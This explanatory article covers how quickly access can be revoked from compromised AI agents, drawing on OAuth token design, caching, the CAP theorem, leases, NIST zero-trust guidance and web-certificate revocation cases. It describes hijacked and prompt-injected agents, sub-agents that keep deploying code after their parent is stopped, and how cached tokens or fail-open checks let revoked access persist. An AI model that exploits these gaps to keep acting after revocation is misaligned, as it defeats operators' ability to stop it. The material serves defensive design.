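# Revocation latency for compromised AI agents: why access cannot be withdrawn instantly, and how fast is fast enough

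## What revocation is and why it takes time

Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or permission before it expires. Administrators revoke the accounts of departing staff, and certificate authorities revoke the certificates of websites whose keys have leaked. Operators of AI agents now need to revoke access too. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools and online services, using credentials that a person or company has given it. An attacker can compromise an agent by stealing those credentials or by steering it with instructions planted in something it reads (prompt injection). The operator will then want to cut off the agent's access at once, but in practice this always takes some time. Revocation latency is the time between the order to revoke and the last request that any service accepts under the revoked authority.

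Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. At 13:35 a login service in Frankfurt gives the agent an access token, a string that grants certain permissions to whoever presents it. The token is valid for one hour, and services in Frankfurt, Virginia and Singapore all accept it. At 14:00 someone on the security staff orders the token revoked. The login service is the issuer, which means it grants credentials and records their revocation. It updates its record within milliseconds.

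But refund requests do not pass through the issuer. Each service has its own verifier, the component that decides whether to accept a credential. The Frankfurt verifier queries the issuer on every call, so it refuses the agent's next one. The Virginia verifier reuses each answer from the issuer for 60 seconds. Its latest answer is from 13:59:50, so it accepts the token until 14:00:50. The Singapore verifier never queries the issuer. It checks only the signature and the expiry time written into the token, so it accepts the token until 14:35. The revocation latency is therefore 35 minutes, although the issuer acted almost immediately.

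OAuth 2.0, the framework that many online services use to grant software limited access, leaves the design of tokens open. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how that design affects revocation. A self-contained token carries its permissions inside it, so a verifier can check it without contacting the issuer. A handle refers to data that the issuer holds, so the verifier has to look it up each time. Revoking a handle is easy, because the next lookup fails. Revoking a self-contained token immediately requires an extra channel between issuer and verifier, which the 2013 specification left to each implementer. As API Evangelist (2026) explains, a signature proves that the issuer made a statement, but not that the statement still holds. To check that, the verifier needs more recent information than the token contains.

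Short token lifetimes also limit the damage. The issuer gives the agent an access token that lasts a few minutes and a longer-lived refresh token to exchange for new ones. To revoke access, the issuer refuses the next exchange. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, suggest a lifetime of about five minutes. If a revocation order arrived at a random moment, the current access token would then remain valid for two and a half minutes on average, and five at most.

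The OAuth specification states that invalidation takes place immediately, but adds that in practice it may reach some servers before others. It requires issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. An operator whose issuer meets only the minimum can revoke the refresh token, receive a success code, and still have a live access token in circulation.

### What the operator has to revoke

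The problem is often something other than a single token, so revoking one token may not solve it. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) distinguishes several threats that call for different responses.

When a credential is stolen, the agent may be behaving normally while a thief uses a copy of its token from another machine. Shutting down the agent does not stop the thief. The operator has to revoke the stolen credential and any access the thief gained with it, then give the agent a new credential.

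A hijacked agent still holds its own credentials and uses them for the attacker's ends. Revoking a single token is not enough, because the agent can request another. The operator has to withdraw everything the agent holds and its right to obtain more. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a way for a security tool to ask the issuer, in a single request, to revoke all of a user's existing tokens. When an agent has delegated authority to other agents, the operator has to revoke their access too. Deochake describes a coding assistant that sends out 50 sub-agents, each with a token that lasts an hour. The operator notices bad patches and terminates the assistant, but the sub-agents keep committing and deploying code until their own tokens expire.

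The theft of an issuing key is worse than either. The attacker can keep signing new tokens that the issuer has never seen, so a list of revoked tokens is useless. Verifiers have to stop trusting the key, which means every one of them has to receive a new set of trusted keys. A verifier that checks only signatures can't detect a forgery, but one that looks tokens up might, if the issuer keeps a record of the tokens it issued.

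(Prompt injection can lead from one of these situations to another. Subramanian and Sengupta treat the leaking of credentials through an injected agent as a central danger, so an operator who finds a hijacked agent should probably assume that its tokens have been copied too.)

### Where the time goes

Exposure time runs from the compromise to the last harmful effect and has five stages. Detection lasts until somebody notices the compromise, and decision lasts until somebody gives the order to revoke access. Propagation is the time the order takes to get from the issuer to the verifiers. Enforcement is the further time until each verifier refuses requests, which may include waiting for a cached answer to expire. In the last stage, leftover work, requests that a service accepted earlier continue to take effect. Revocation latency covers only propagation and enforcement.

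Suppose the attacker in the retailer's case got in at 09:10, an alarm went off at 13:40, and staff took twenty minutes to decide to revoke the agent's access. Revocation took another 35 minutes, until 14:35. At 14:20 the agent, which still had access in Singapore, queued a batch of refunds that the payment system would pay out at 18:00. Exposure therefore lasted eight hours and fifty minutes, of which revocation latency made up 35 minutes. Halving the latency would have shut the agent out at 14:17:30, which would have prevented this batch but not one queued at 14:05. Emptying the queue before 18:00 would have stopped a batch queued at either time.

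What revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has got, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. It can block future reads of a database, but it does not cancel a request that a service has already received, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If an agent's purchase request times out and the operator then revokes the agent's permission, the agent cannot retry, but the operator still does not know whether the purchase went through.

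Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has exited. A remote queue still holds a message from the agent, however, and a worker elsewhere can still turn an earlier reservation into a real transaction. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor retiring the authority at the issuer was enough on its own to stop an already scheduled effect. The effect stopped only when the service about to carry it out had its own barrier. The tests are small and involve no outside providers, but the mechanism is clear. It also explains why receipt of an order proves little about completion, the subject of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

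### Why the delay cannot be zero

Even if detection were instant and the queue were empty, revocation would still take some time, for three reasons. Each is harder to engineer away than the last.

Light covers roughly 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so a revocation order needs about 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 km, before any delay in routers or servers. An agent making 100 calls a second can make six calls in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the general rule that the number of unauthorized calls is at most the agent's call rate multiplied by the delay. To get that number near zero, the order would have to arrive in less than the gap between two calls. At 100 calls a second the gap is 10 milliseconds, in which light travels 2,000 km through fibre. That rate is fast for a single agent that has to generate text between actions, but not for a thief running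 a script or for many sub-agents working at once. Delays that were tolerable for people may therefore not be tolerable for software. In 60 seconds, a person making one request a second makes 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second makes 6,000.

Six calls may do no harm, or one of them may delete a database. The second step usually adds far more delay than the first, because verifiers store decisions and keep using them after they are out of date. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, the specification for querying an issuer about a token, Richer (2015) allows a verifier to keep the answer for a while, but warns that a revoked token can still work during that time. Parakhin goes further and treats every token as a stored copy of a permission that was valid when the issuer granted it. In his simulation, at 100 calls per time step, sending the revocation over a network with a five-step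 delay let through 500 calls, while waiting for a 60-step lifetime to end let through 6,000. The figures were identical in every run, so they illustrate how the call rate multiplies with the delay but don't test this on a real network.

An operator can shorten the storage time. The third step is harder to control, because a verifier may lose contact with the issuer during a partition, a network failure that stops some machines from reaching others. The verifier then cannot tell whether somebody has just revoked a token. It can fail closed, refusing requests until it can confirm current authorization, but this turns away agents with valid tokens. Or it can fail open, allowing requests at the risk of accepting a revoked token.

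Better software does not remove the choice. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured as much for web services in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it. The result is known as the CAP theorem, after three properties that no system can have together:

- Consistency: every operation appears to happen at a single instant, so a read that starts after a write has finished returns the new value.
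- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

To prove the theorem, suppose the machines are split into two groups and the network drops every message between them. A write finishes in one group, and then a read arrives in the other. Availability requires the second group to answer, but its machines have received exactly the same messages as if the write had never happened. They therefore return the old value, which violates consistency. The theorem applies to revocation because revoking a token is a write and a verifier's check is a read. A verifier can't avoid the problem by always answering "revoked", because that answer is equally wrong for a token nobody has revoked.

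Gilbert and Lynch show that the impossibility holds even if every machine has a clock and messages either arrive within a known time or not at all. With clocks, a system can still make the weaker guarantee that stale answers will stop within a fixed time after the partition heals. This is little help to an operator with a compromised agent, because the time is counted from when the network is repaired, not from when the operator orders the revocation.

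### Waiting instead of reaching everyone

A limit counted from the order itself was available before the theorem. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. The server grants each workstation a lease, which is the right to use its copy for a fixed term without checking back. The server does not change the file until each leaseholder has approved the change or its lease has expired. In the paper's example, the term is 10 seconds. If the server has a new version to install and one workstation is unreachable, the server waits at most 10 seconds, because after that the workstation may no longer use the old copy.

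In revocation, permission takes the place of the file and the verifier takes the place of the workstation. An issuer that grants permission for 10 seconds at a time can revoke it by declining to renew it and waiting for it to expire, without having to reach every machine. A token's lifetime works as a lease in the same way, and Deochake's signed heartbeats extend the idea to families of agents.

Leases are still subject to the CAP theorem. A verifier cut off from the issuer must refuse all requests once the lease expires, even valid ones, so the system gives up availability after a delay that its designers chose. The guarantee also depends on clocks, because a verifier whose clock runs slow will accept a permission that has already expired by the issuer's clock. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the recipient subtract the message delay and an allowance for clock error from the lease term.

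### Querying the issuer on every call

The obvious solution is for verifiers to store nothing and query the issuer on every call, as the Frankfurt one did. This eliminates stale decisions except for requests already in flight. The issuer may answer "active" a millisecond before the revocation order arrives, and the verifier will then let that request through. Richer mentions querying on every call as an option for highly sensitive environments, and Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra delay is acceptable in most cases.

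An 80-millisecond revocation check on each call adds 40 seconds to a task of 500 sequential calls. That is 4% more time if each call takes two seconds, but 80% more if each takes a tenth of a second. Delegation can multiply the delay, because a verifier may have to check each link in the chain of agents that passed the authority along. Four sequential checks per call would increase the delay from 40 seconds to 160.

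Checking every call also puts load on the issuer. The prototype of the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, checked with its server each time a user opened a file, and the checks overloaded the server as the system grew. The designers switched to notifying workstations of changes, which cut the traffic, but a workstation that lost contact could then use stale data for up to ten minutes. Leases are a compromise between these two approaches. In Gray and Cheriton's model, the server handles 2NR/(1 + Rt) checking messages a second, where N is the number of clients, R is the number of reads each makes per second, and t is the lease term in seconds as the client experiences it. At the 0.864 reads a second they measured, a 10-second lease cuts this traffic to about a tenth. For an agent making 100 calls a second, the same lease replaces about a thousand checks with one, but each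 call that skips a check is one the agent could still make after being revoked.

The most serious objection is that checking every call makes everything depend on the checker. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had an outage that began in Service Control, the system that checks requests to Google's programming interfaces. Service Control had received new code two weeks earlier. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, that code lacked appropriate error handling, and a policy change at about 10:45 Pacific time triggered the failure. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, describes services that could not obtain authorization. GitLab's *Incident Review* records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to its software platform, with several services completely down. Service Control does not issue tokens, but like a token issuer, it is a central check that requests have to pass.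 BTW Media notes that existing streaming and infrastructure resources escaped the direct effects, so services that could rely on earlier authorization decisions held up better than those that needed new ones.

According to the copy of Google's report that its customer Ventrata published, Google's remedy was to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through when a check fails. That seems sensible for usage quotas, since the worst outcome is that some customers temporarily exceed their limits. But if revocation checks failed open, a revoked token would work again whenever the checker was down, and an attacker who could cut a verifier off from the issuer could cause this deliberately.

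## What zero-trust standards ask for

Corporate security used to depend mainly on a perimeter. A firewall kept outsiders off the company network, but anyone who had logged in from inside it, or any attacker who got past the firewall, could reach a broad range of systems. Zero trust addresses this weakness by never granting access based on network location or past approval alone.

The main reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and usually known as SP 800-207. It describes zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network where an attacker may already be present. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. The publication covers software as well as people, since it uses "subject"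 for whoever requests access, including applications and other non-human entities.

If past approval has no bearing on new requests, a token granted at 13:35 should not be a reason to accept a refund request at 14:20. In practice, SP 800-207 leaves a good deal of room for systems to accept the request because of that token.

Rose and colleagues compare access control to an airport, where passengers go through screening and then wait near the gates, in an area where everyone is treated as trusted. They call this area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because a checkpoint can't control what happens past it. The comparison also applies to revocation. If the police learn that an already screened passenger used a stolen passport, giving the screeners new instructions won't remove that passenger from the departure lounge. Somebody has to go in and find the passenger,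 or staff have to check again at the gate. For an AI agent, the lounge might be a group of databases behind a single gateway.

### How a revocation passes through the system

SP 800-207 divides access control among three components. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path between the subject and the resource, and generates any token the session needs. The policy enforcement point sits in that path and lets traffic through or cuts it off, so it does the verifier's job. The three communicate over a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries the agent's requests.

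Suppose the retailer puts its refund service behind such a system, and the agent starts issuing refunds for an attacker. Activity logs record the refunds, and the policy engine receives these records. The engine compares them with its policy and revokes the agent's access. The policy administrator then signals the enforcement point, which shuts the connection. Each step takes time, but Rose and colleagues don't say how long any of them takes.

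The wait for evidence can easily be the longest. A policy engine that judges each request without regard to history is faster but may miss an attacker who stays within the agent's permitted role. An engine that also considers recent behaviour is more likely to catch one. In the publication's example, an employee in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and opening more than 100 triggers an alert. If the same threshold applied to the retailer's agent, a hijacked agent issuing one refund a second would cross it in under two minutes. An agent that kept to 30 refunds a day would never cross it and would keep its access until something else revealed the attack.

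A revocation order may also have to travel between cloud providers. For a company that uses several, Rose and colleagues place an enforcement point at each application and data source, while the policy engine and administrator may run on yet another provider's machines. Moving enforcement closer to the resources shrinks the zone in which anything already admitted is trusted, but it also increases the number of places the order has to reach.

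A clear advantage of this arrangement over relying on tokens alone is that an operator can cut off an agent while its token is still valid. SP 800-207 asks companies to make their resources reachable only through an enforcement point. If they do, the operator can block the agent's requests there, before they reach a service like the one in Singapore. But the operator needs control of the enforcement point. Many cloud applications may not let customers install their own, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent that works through other companies' services will often depend on those companies' verifiers.

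Control-plane failures complicate revocation. Under SP 800-207, resources cannot connect to each other without the administrator's permission, so an attacker who blocks access to the administrator can disrupt the whole company. New connections, at least, fail closed, which Rose and colleagues treat as a threat to availability. But if a session is already open, the engine may have decided to end it while the administrator cannot send the order to the enforcement point. The agent then keeps working unless the enforcement point closes sessions by itself after losing contact or after a fixed time. Rose and colleagues suggest replicating enforcement in several locations, which should keep more of the company running but does not get an order through to a location that is cut off.

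### Two readings of "continuous"

People often summarize zero trust as continuous verification, and three of the seven tenets in SP 800-207 bear on what that means. Under Tenet 3, access is granted one session at a time after an evaluation of trust, but that evaluation may have happened only "sometime recently" and not directly before the transaction. Tenet 4 bases access on dynamic policy, which can take account of the subject's behaviour, the time of day and reports of active attacks. Tenet 6 calls for constant reassessment but leaves it to each organization's policy when to authenticate and authorize the subject again. Possible triggers include the passage of time, a request for a new resource and unusual activity. The policy is supposed to balance security against availability, usability and cost.

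"Continuous" can mean that the system makes a fresh decision for every request the agent makes. The definition of zero trust supports this reading, as does the text's warning against treating all later requests as valid because the subject once logged in. "Continuous" can also mean that the system decides at the start of a session and revisits the decision at intervals or when conditions change. The phrase "sometime recently" and the list of triggers in tenet 6 fit this second reading better.

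How much the two readings differ depends on what counts as a session. The security vendor iboss (2022) quotes a NIST passage that describes the ideal session as one identity using one privilege on one resource, or even as a single operation, similar to an API call. If every call is its own session, the two readings are nearly the same. But NIST also acknowledges in the passage that products may not allow such fine control, and may define a session as a connection with set privileges "for a period of time". Immediately after the quotation, iboss says that a NIST session is a single operation, omitting this qualification. An operator comparing products therefore needs to know what each vendor means by "session".

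The two readings lead to very different results for cached tokens. Under the per-request reading, the retailer's Frankfurt verifier would comply because it queries the issuer on every call. The Virginia verifier, which reuses answers for 60 seconds, would not comply, and neither would the Singapore verifier, which relies on a decision that can be an hour old. Under the re-evaluation reading, all three could comply if the retailer's policy allowed an hour between checks. The 35-minute delay in Singapore would then be within the allowed limit.

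A new decision can also rest on old information, as it does each time the Singapore verifier checks a token. A policy engine that checks every call but receives its logs in five-minute batches can keep approving a hijacked agent for up to five minutes after evidence of the hijacking is logged. A useful policy would therefore limit both the time between decisions and the age of the information behind them.

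Re-evaluating access on a timer has a known maximum delay, provided the clocks are right and the check uses current information. Re-evaluating it in response to an event, such as a theft report, can be much faster. But if the message about the event is lost, the old permission lasts until something else ends it, as with the stale files in the Andrew system. An operator can combine the two, using events for speed and a short token lifetime to limit the delay when a message is lost. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is a deployed example of the event-driven approach.

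### Ending a live session in the laboratory

NIST followed its architecture with a practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35; Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025). The guide describes 19 example systems, or "builds", that NIST assembled in laboratories with 24 technology companies. The goal was to enforce security policy "dynamically and in near-real-time", but the guide gives no number for how fast that is.

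The guide mostly follows the re-evaluation reading. The system periodically re-evaluates each open session, and company policy determines how often the subject has to authenticate again and which changes end the session. In two of the earliest builds, a session that failed these periodic checks would "eventually be terminated". An operator planning for a hijacked agent would need to know how long that takes.

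One group of tests starts with an open session and then changes something. For example, the user or device fails to reauthenticate, or the subject tries to reach a resource that is off limits. The system should then withdraw access. The guide has separate scenarios for revoking access that a subject previously had and for terminating a session in progress, which is sensible because a system could do one and fail at the other. In another scenario, a request arrives from a device already under suspicion. The system should refuse the request and close any other sessions open under the same identity, as an operator would want for a hijacked agent with several connections.

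These scenarios specify an outcome but no deadline, so a build that closed the session in one second and one that took ten minutes would both have succeeded. All the scenarios were in scope only for the last 13 of the 19 builds. The first three left out both the stolen-credential and the live-session scenarios, and two of the next three left out the live-session ones.

An earlier draft of the guide, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), gives more detail on what should happen after a theft. The test involves two requests under the same user's identity, one from the real user and one from a thief who has defeated every method of authentication. If the thief logs in alone before anyone reports the theft, the draft's desired outcome is that the thief gets access. If the thief is already logged in when the real user tries, the system should refuse the real user and limit the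 thief's access, because at that point it cannot distinguish between them.

Once someone reports the theft, the user receives new credentials and attempts with the old ones should fail. In some cases, all open sessions should be terminated, including the real user's, and in others their access should only be limited. NIST did not say how soon after the report this should happen. For an AI agent, limiting access could still let the thief do harm, depending on which permissions remain.

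Borchert and colleagues also found obstacles that faster networks would not remove. In one build, a Forescout product could receive reports from Microsoft's device manager, Intune, that a device broke the security rules, but it could not send its own findings back. If Forescout's tools detected a problem with a device outside Microsoft's directory, Microsoft's login service would not receive that information and so could not block the device. More generally, decision points within one company, each with its own policies, typically did not share information. One might have a record that a device was unsafe while another had a record that its user was behaving suspiciously. An operator who wants to revoke an agent's access in a company with several decision points has to know about every one that might still grant it.

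Hamlin (2025), writing for the access-control company SGNL, criticizes the builds for relying largely on periodic checks and on privileges that remain in place between them. SGNL has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the guide's repeated use of "periodically" supports it. However, several of the live-session tests end access in response to an event, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden resource, rather than at a scheduled check.

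### Software agents

SP 800-207 appeared before the present generation of AI agents, but it has a short section on AI and other software agents that manage security on company networks. It says that how these agents should authenticate themselves to zero-trust components is an open issue. An agent may face weaker authentication requirements than a human administrator, for instance needing only a secret key where a person would also need a second factor. The section also describes the two threats discussed earlier, the hijacked agent, which an attacker tricks into doing something the attacker has no permission to do, and the stolen credential, which an attacker uses to impersonate the agent.

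Rose and colleagues suggest regular retuning as a remedy for the mistakes that automated tools make in telling attacks from normal activity. The section adds nothing on revocation beyond the general scheme. Elsewhere, they note that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. Zero trust should stop a hijacked refund agent from opening the payroll database, but the agent can go on issuing refunds until someone or something revokes its access.

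In the SP 1800-35 tests that most resemble an agent at work, one service calls another through a programming interface. Borchert and colleagues vary where the two services run, from a company's own premises to containers side by side in the cloud, and whether policy authorizes the call. The scenario descriptions do not include revoking a service's access partway through a series of calls. The live-session tests do include that kind of change, but they are written around users and their devices. A test that combined the two, with a service losing its authorization while making many calls a second, would be closer to what operators of AI agents need.

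### No maximum time

The tenets and architecture of SP 800-207 and the session rules and test scenarios of SP 1800-35 set no maximum revocation time. They call for an organization to re-evaluate access and be able to end it, but leave the speed to its own policy. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, addresses revocation more directly in AC-3(8), on revoking access authorizations, and AC-2(13), on disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. Both controls also appear to leave the timing to each organization.

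The omission seems deliberate. Rose (2021), in *Zero Trust Reality*, a talk about SP 800-207, said there was "no hard guidance in this document" and that it was meant more as a set of definitions. The practice guide describes its examples as voluntary. Leaving the number out is also defensible. SP 800-207 tells organizations to base access policies on the acceptable risk for each business process, and a delay that is harmless for an agent that reads public web pages could be ruinous for one that moves money.

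A customer can learn very little about revocation from the words "zero trust" on a product or in a contract. One supplier may cut off a compromised agent in a second and another in an hour, and each can point to a policy that permits its delay. To hold a supplier to specific revocation terms, the customer has to write them into the policy or contract: which events trigger revocation, how old a cached decision may be, what happens to sessions that are already open, and whether an enforcement point that loses contact with the policy engine keeps letting the agent through.

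## Web certificates: a 24-hour rule in practice

Website certificates have a written deadline for revocation, which zero-trust standards lack, and certificate authorities (CAs) have worked under it since 2012. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as example.com. The site keeps the matching private key secret, and a thief who copies that key can pose as the site to any browser that accepts the certificate. The issuer is a CA and the verifiers are visitors' browsers, so a revocation has to reach billions of devices that neither the CA nor the site controls.

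A certificate works like a self-contained token, so a browser has to learn of a revocation through a separate channel.

### Revocation lists and online checks

The older way to check for revocation is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a CA lists the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the file and looks for the certificate it is checking. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports about three thousand active lists totalling 300 MB. A browser would have to download them repeatedly to stay current, and no browser does so daily.

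With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the CA one serial number instead of downloading a list, and gets back a signed answer such as "good" or "revoked". This resembles the Frankfurt verifier's query on every call, except that the answer may be days old. The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, allow an OCSP answer to remain valid for up to ten days. An attacker who saved a "good" answer just before the revocation could keep presenting it until it expired.

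Browsers have generally accepted a certificate when an OCSP query about it got no answer, a policy known as failing open. Otherwise, an outage at a large CA would have made all of its customers' sites unreachable, and so would a hotel network that blocked the query. But failing open removes most of the protection. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker normally has to get between the visitor and the real site (Mint, *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys*, 2026), and from there can usually discard the OCSP query too. The check can still catch an attacker who can divert only one site's traffic, but it fails against anyone who controls the visitor's network.

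### Which faults get 24 hours

Under the June 2026 version of the Baseline Requirements, a CA has 24 hours to revoke a website's certificate in any of these cases:

- The site's operator asks for it in writing.
- The operator reports that nobody authorized the original request.
- The CA obtains evidence that someone has stolen or exposed the private key.
- The CA learns of a proven method for easily computing the private key from the public one.
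- The CA obtains evidence that its check of who controls the domain was unreliable.

For a longer list of faults, the CA should revoke within 24 hours but has up to five days. These faults include misuse of the certificate, inaccurate information in it, a breach of the customer's agreement and most technical violations of the rules. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) introduced the five-day category in a ballot named "Revocation Timeline Extension". Before that, the 24-hour limit applied to all faults.

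A certificate authority has one day to revoke a certificate if its key is stolen, but five days if its rightful owner misuses it. The same rule for AI agents would give an operator more time to deal with a hijacked agent than with a stolen token, which is hard to justify when a hijacked agent can do just as much damage.

When somebody reports a problem, the time limit runs from when the certificate authority receives the report until it publishes the revocation. The limit therefore includes the investigation and the decision whether to revoke, which revocation latency leaves out.

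### DigiCert's five days

In July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, had to apply the 24-hour rule to tens of thousands of certificates at once. Before issuing a certificate, a CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. DigiCert sometimes did this by giving the customer a random string to publish in the domain's public address records. In one variant, the string had to start with an underscore so that it could never match a real subdomain. As DigiCert (2024) explains, software introduced from August 2019 omitted the underscore in some cases, and the company took almost five years to notice.

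DigiCert said the chance of a random string matching a real subdomain was negligible. But the fault was in the domain check, so the 24-hour rule applied regardless of the risk. The fault affected 83,267 website certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

The times below are in UTC and come from *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's public report on the delay. DigiCert filed its first incident report at 02:17 on 29 July. At 22:36 it had a list of the affected certificates and told customers it would revoke them within 24 hours. One customer, Alegeus, went to court. *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (Censys, 2024) describes Alegeus as a healthcare financial technology company that feared clients would lose access. At about 19:00 on 30 July, before DigiCert had a chance to respond, a federal court in Utah prohibited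 it from revoking Alegeus's certificates for up to seven days.

The order covered only Alegeus, but within an hour DigiCert had extended the deadline for every customer to 19:30 on 3 August, though at first it meant to allow the extra days only in exceptional circumstances. It had also been hearing from operators of critical infrastructure who could not replace their certificates in time. So many customers claimed exceptional circumstances that staff could not keep up with reviewing the claims, and on 1 August DigiCert gave everyone who had not already finished until the 3rd. Alegeus got its replacements, and the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the order, which it did on 3 August. DigiCert revoked the last of the website certificates that evening.

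DigiCert says this took just under 117 hours, counting from when it had the list of certificates. Rowley calls the rules ambiguous about when the count should start. Counting from the first incident report gives 137 hours, and by that count the 24 hours had expired long before the court acted. Critics in the discussion under Rowley's report asked why compiling the list had taken most of a day. DigiCert replied that the only team with access to the data had not been readily available at first, and that halving the time would still not have given customers long enough.

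Customers needed longer partly because the notice did not reach all of them. Some never received the email, and others took it for phishing. DigiCert also put a banner in its customer portal, but many customers did not log in during those five days. Most still replaced certificates by hand. Even some with automated renewal could not meet the deadline, because their software renewed on a schedule and could not receive an instruction to renew early. A newer extension to the renewal protocol, ACME Renewal Information (ARI), lets a CA send that instruction. Supporting ARI was the only remedy DigiCert planned.

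One participant in the discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything immediately and notified customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline and left no time for a lawsuit. But for a fault this harmless, it would probably have done much more damage than the delay did. CISA's *DigiCert certificate revocations* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned of disruption to websites and services even with the notice customers had. More worryingly, the same customers would have been just as unprepared if someone had stolen their keys.

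Browser makers' only real way to enforce the rule is to stop trusting a CA. Chrome's representatives told DigiCert that they could not grant exceptions and would not act over this delay alone, though they had previously objected to late revocation becoming routine. Since December 2025, the Baseline Requirements have required every CA to state in its published practices that it has a mass-revocation plan and tests it. An operator of AI agents could usefully do the same. If nobody can issue refunds without the refund agent, staff will hesitate to revoke its access, whatever deadline the policy sets.

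### When browsers stop accepting a certificate

Even after a certificate authority (CA) meets its deadline for revoking a certificate, browsers may still accept it. The CA must publish a new certificate revocation list (CRL) within 24 hours of recording a revocation, but the Baseline Requirements' section on "Maximum latency for CRLs" reads "No stipulation". The requirements also don't oblige browsers to check for revocation, and only note that software relying on certificates should do so.

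A browser can keep accepting a certificate long after it has been revoked. Chrome does not normally query certificate authorities about ordinary certificates. It depends on CRLSets, hand-picked lists of revocations that Google sends to the browser daily. Mozilla found that recent CRLSets held about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Chrome users were not protected from the other 99% until the certificates expired. Google presumably picks the revocations it considers most dangerous, but Mozilla doubts that anyone can identify these reliably, since about half of all revocations come without a stated reason.

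Browsers can also block a certificate before its issuer revokes it, as they did in October 2026 after a researcher found that eight certificates of the Indian CA eMudhra had private keys smaller than 256. These were intermediate certificates, which a CA uses to sign other certificates, so anyone who guessed a key could forge a certificate for any website. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), the researcher reported the keys on 17 October, Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates that day, eMudhra revoked them on the 18th, Apple blocked them on the 19th, and Microsoft did so on the 20th. The rules allow a CA seven days to revoke intermediate certificates.

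A user's protection therefore depended more on the browser or operating system than on the CA. Software outside the browsers took longer. The maintainers of the Go programming language and the network company Cloudflare each had to release updates, according to Mint, and old operating systems and smart-home devices may continue to accept the certificates. All of these delays are short compared with the time before anyone noticed the problem. Another CA, Sectigo, had cross-signed the certificates in May 2025, so the keys could have been guessed for about 17 months. Public logs contain no sign that anyone used the keys to issue malicious certificates, though this does not rule out every kind of misuse.

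### Sending browsers the whole list

Mozilla addresses the 300 MB problem with CRLite, which compresses all known revocations into an average of 300 kB of downloads a day. CRLite relies on Certificate Transparency, public logs that record the certificates CAs issue. Because Mozilla can see nearly every certificate a browser might encounter in these logs, it can build a compact filter that tells revoked certificates from valid ones. A single small filter would wrongly flag some valid certificates as revoked, so a second filter corrects those errors.

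Firefox stores the filter on the user's machine, updates it every 12 hours and consults it at each new connection. An attacker can no longer defeat the check by blocking one query, but could still leave the browser with an old filter by blocking updates for long enough. The check is also faster. OCSP queries had delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds, and as CRLite replaced them, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and stopped using OCSP for the most common type of certificate in version 142. Mozilla's *Firefox security privacy newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that CRLite reached Android in version 145.

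With CRLite, the worst-case delay is an estimated 36 hours, plus the time Mozilla needs to collect the CRLs and build the update. The CA now accounts for most of the delay, since it can take up to 24 hours to publish a revocation after a stolen key is reported. If Firefox has just updated, the user then waits up to another 12 hours.

### Letting certificates expire

CAs have been abandoning OCSP. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, shut its service down on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since each query shows the CA which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Another reason was the cost of running the service, which handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Google's CA postponed its own shutdown to 1 May 2026 after users asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025*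 (2025).

Let's Encrypt still publishes CRLs, but it relies more on short certificate lifetimes. In January 2026 it began offering everyone certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and notes that a stolen key can remain useful until the certificate expires, which may take 90 days. The shorter lifetime cuts that to less than a week, even if no browser learns of the theft. For the same reason, the Baseline Requirements do not require revocation for certificates that last seven days or less.

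Six-day certificates, like leases, lapse unless they are renewed. If renewal fails for six days, the site goes down, so its operator has to trust both the renewal automation and the CA. Let's Encrypt has kept the six-day certificates optional and has no plan to make them the default.

The maximum for everyone else is coming down in stages. Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, set out the ballot that the forum passed in April 2025:

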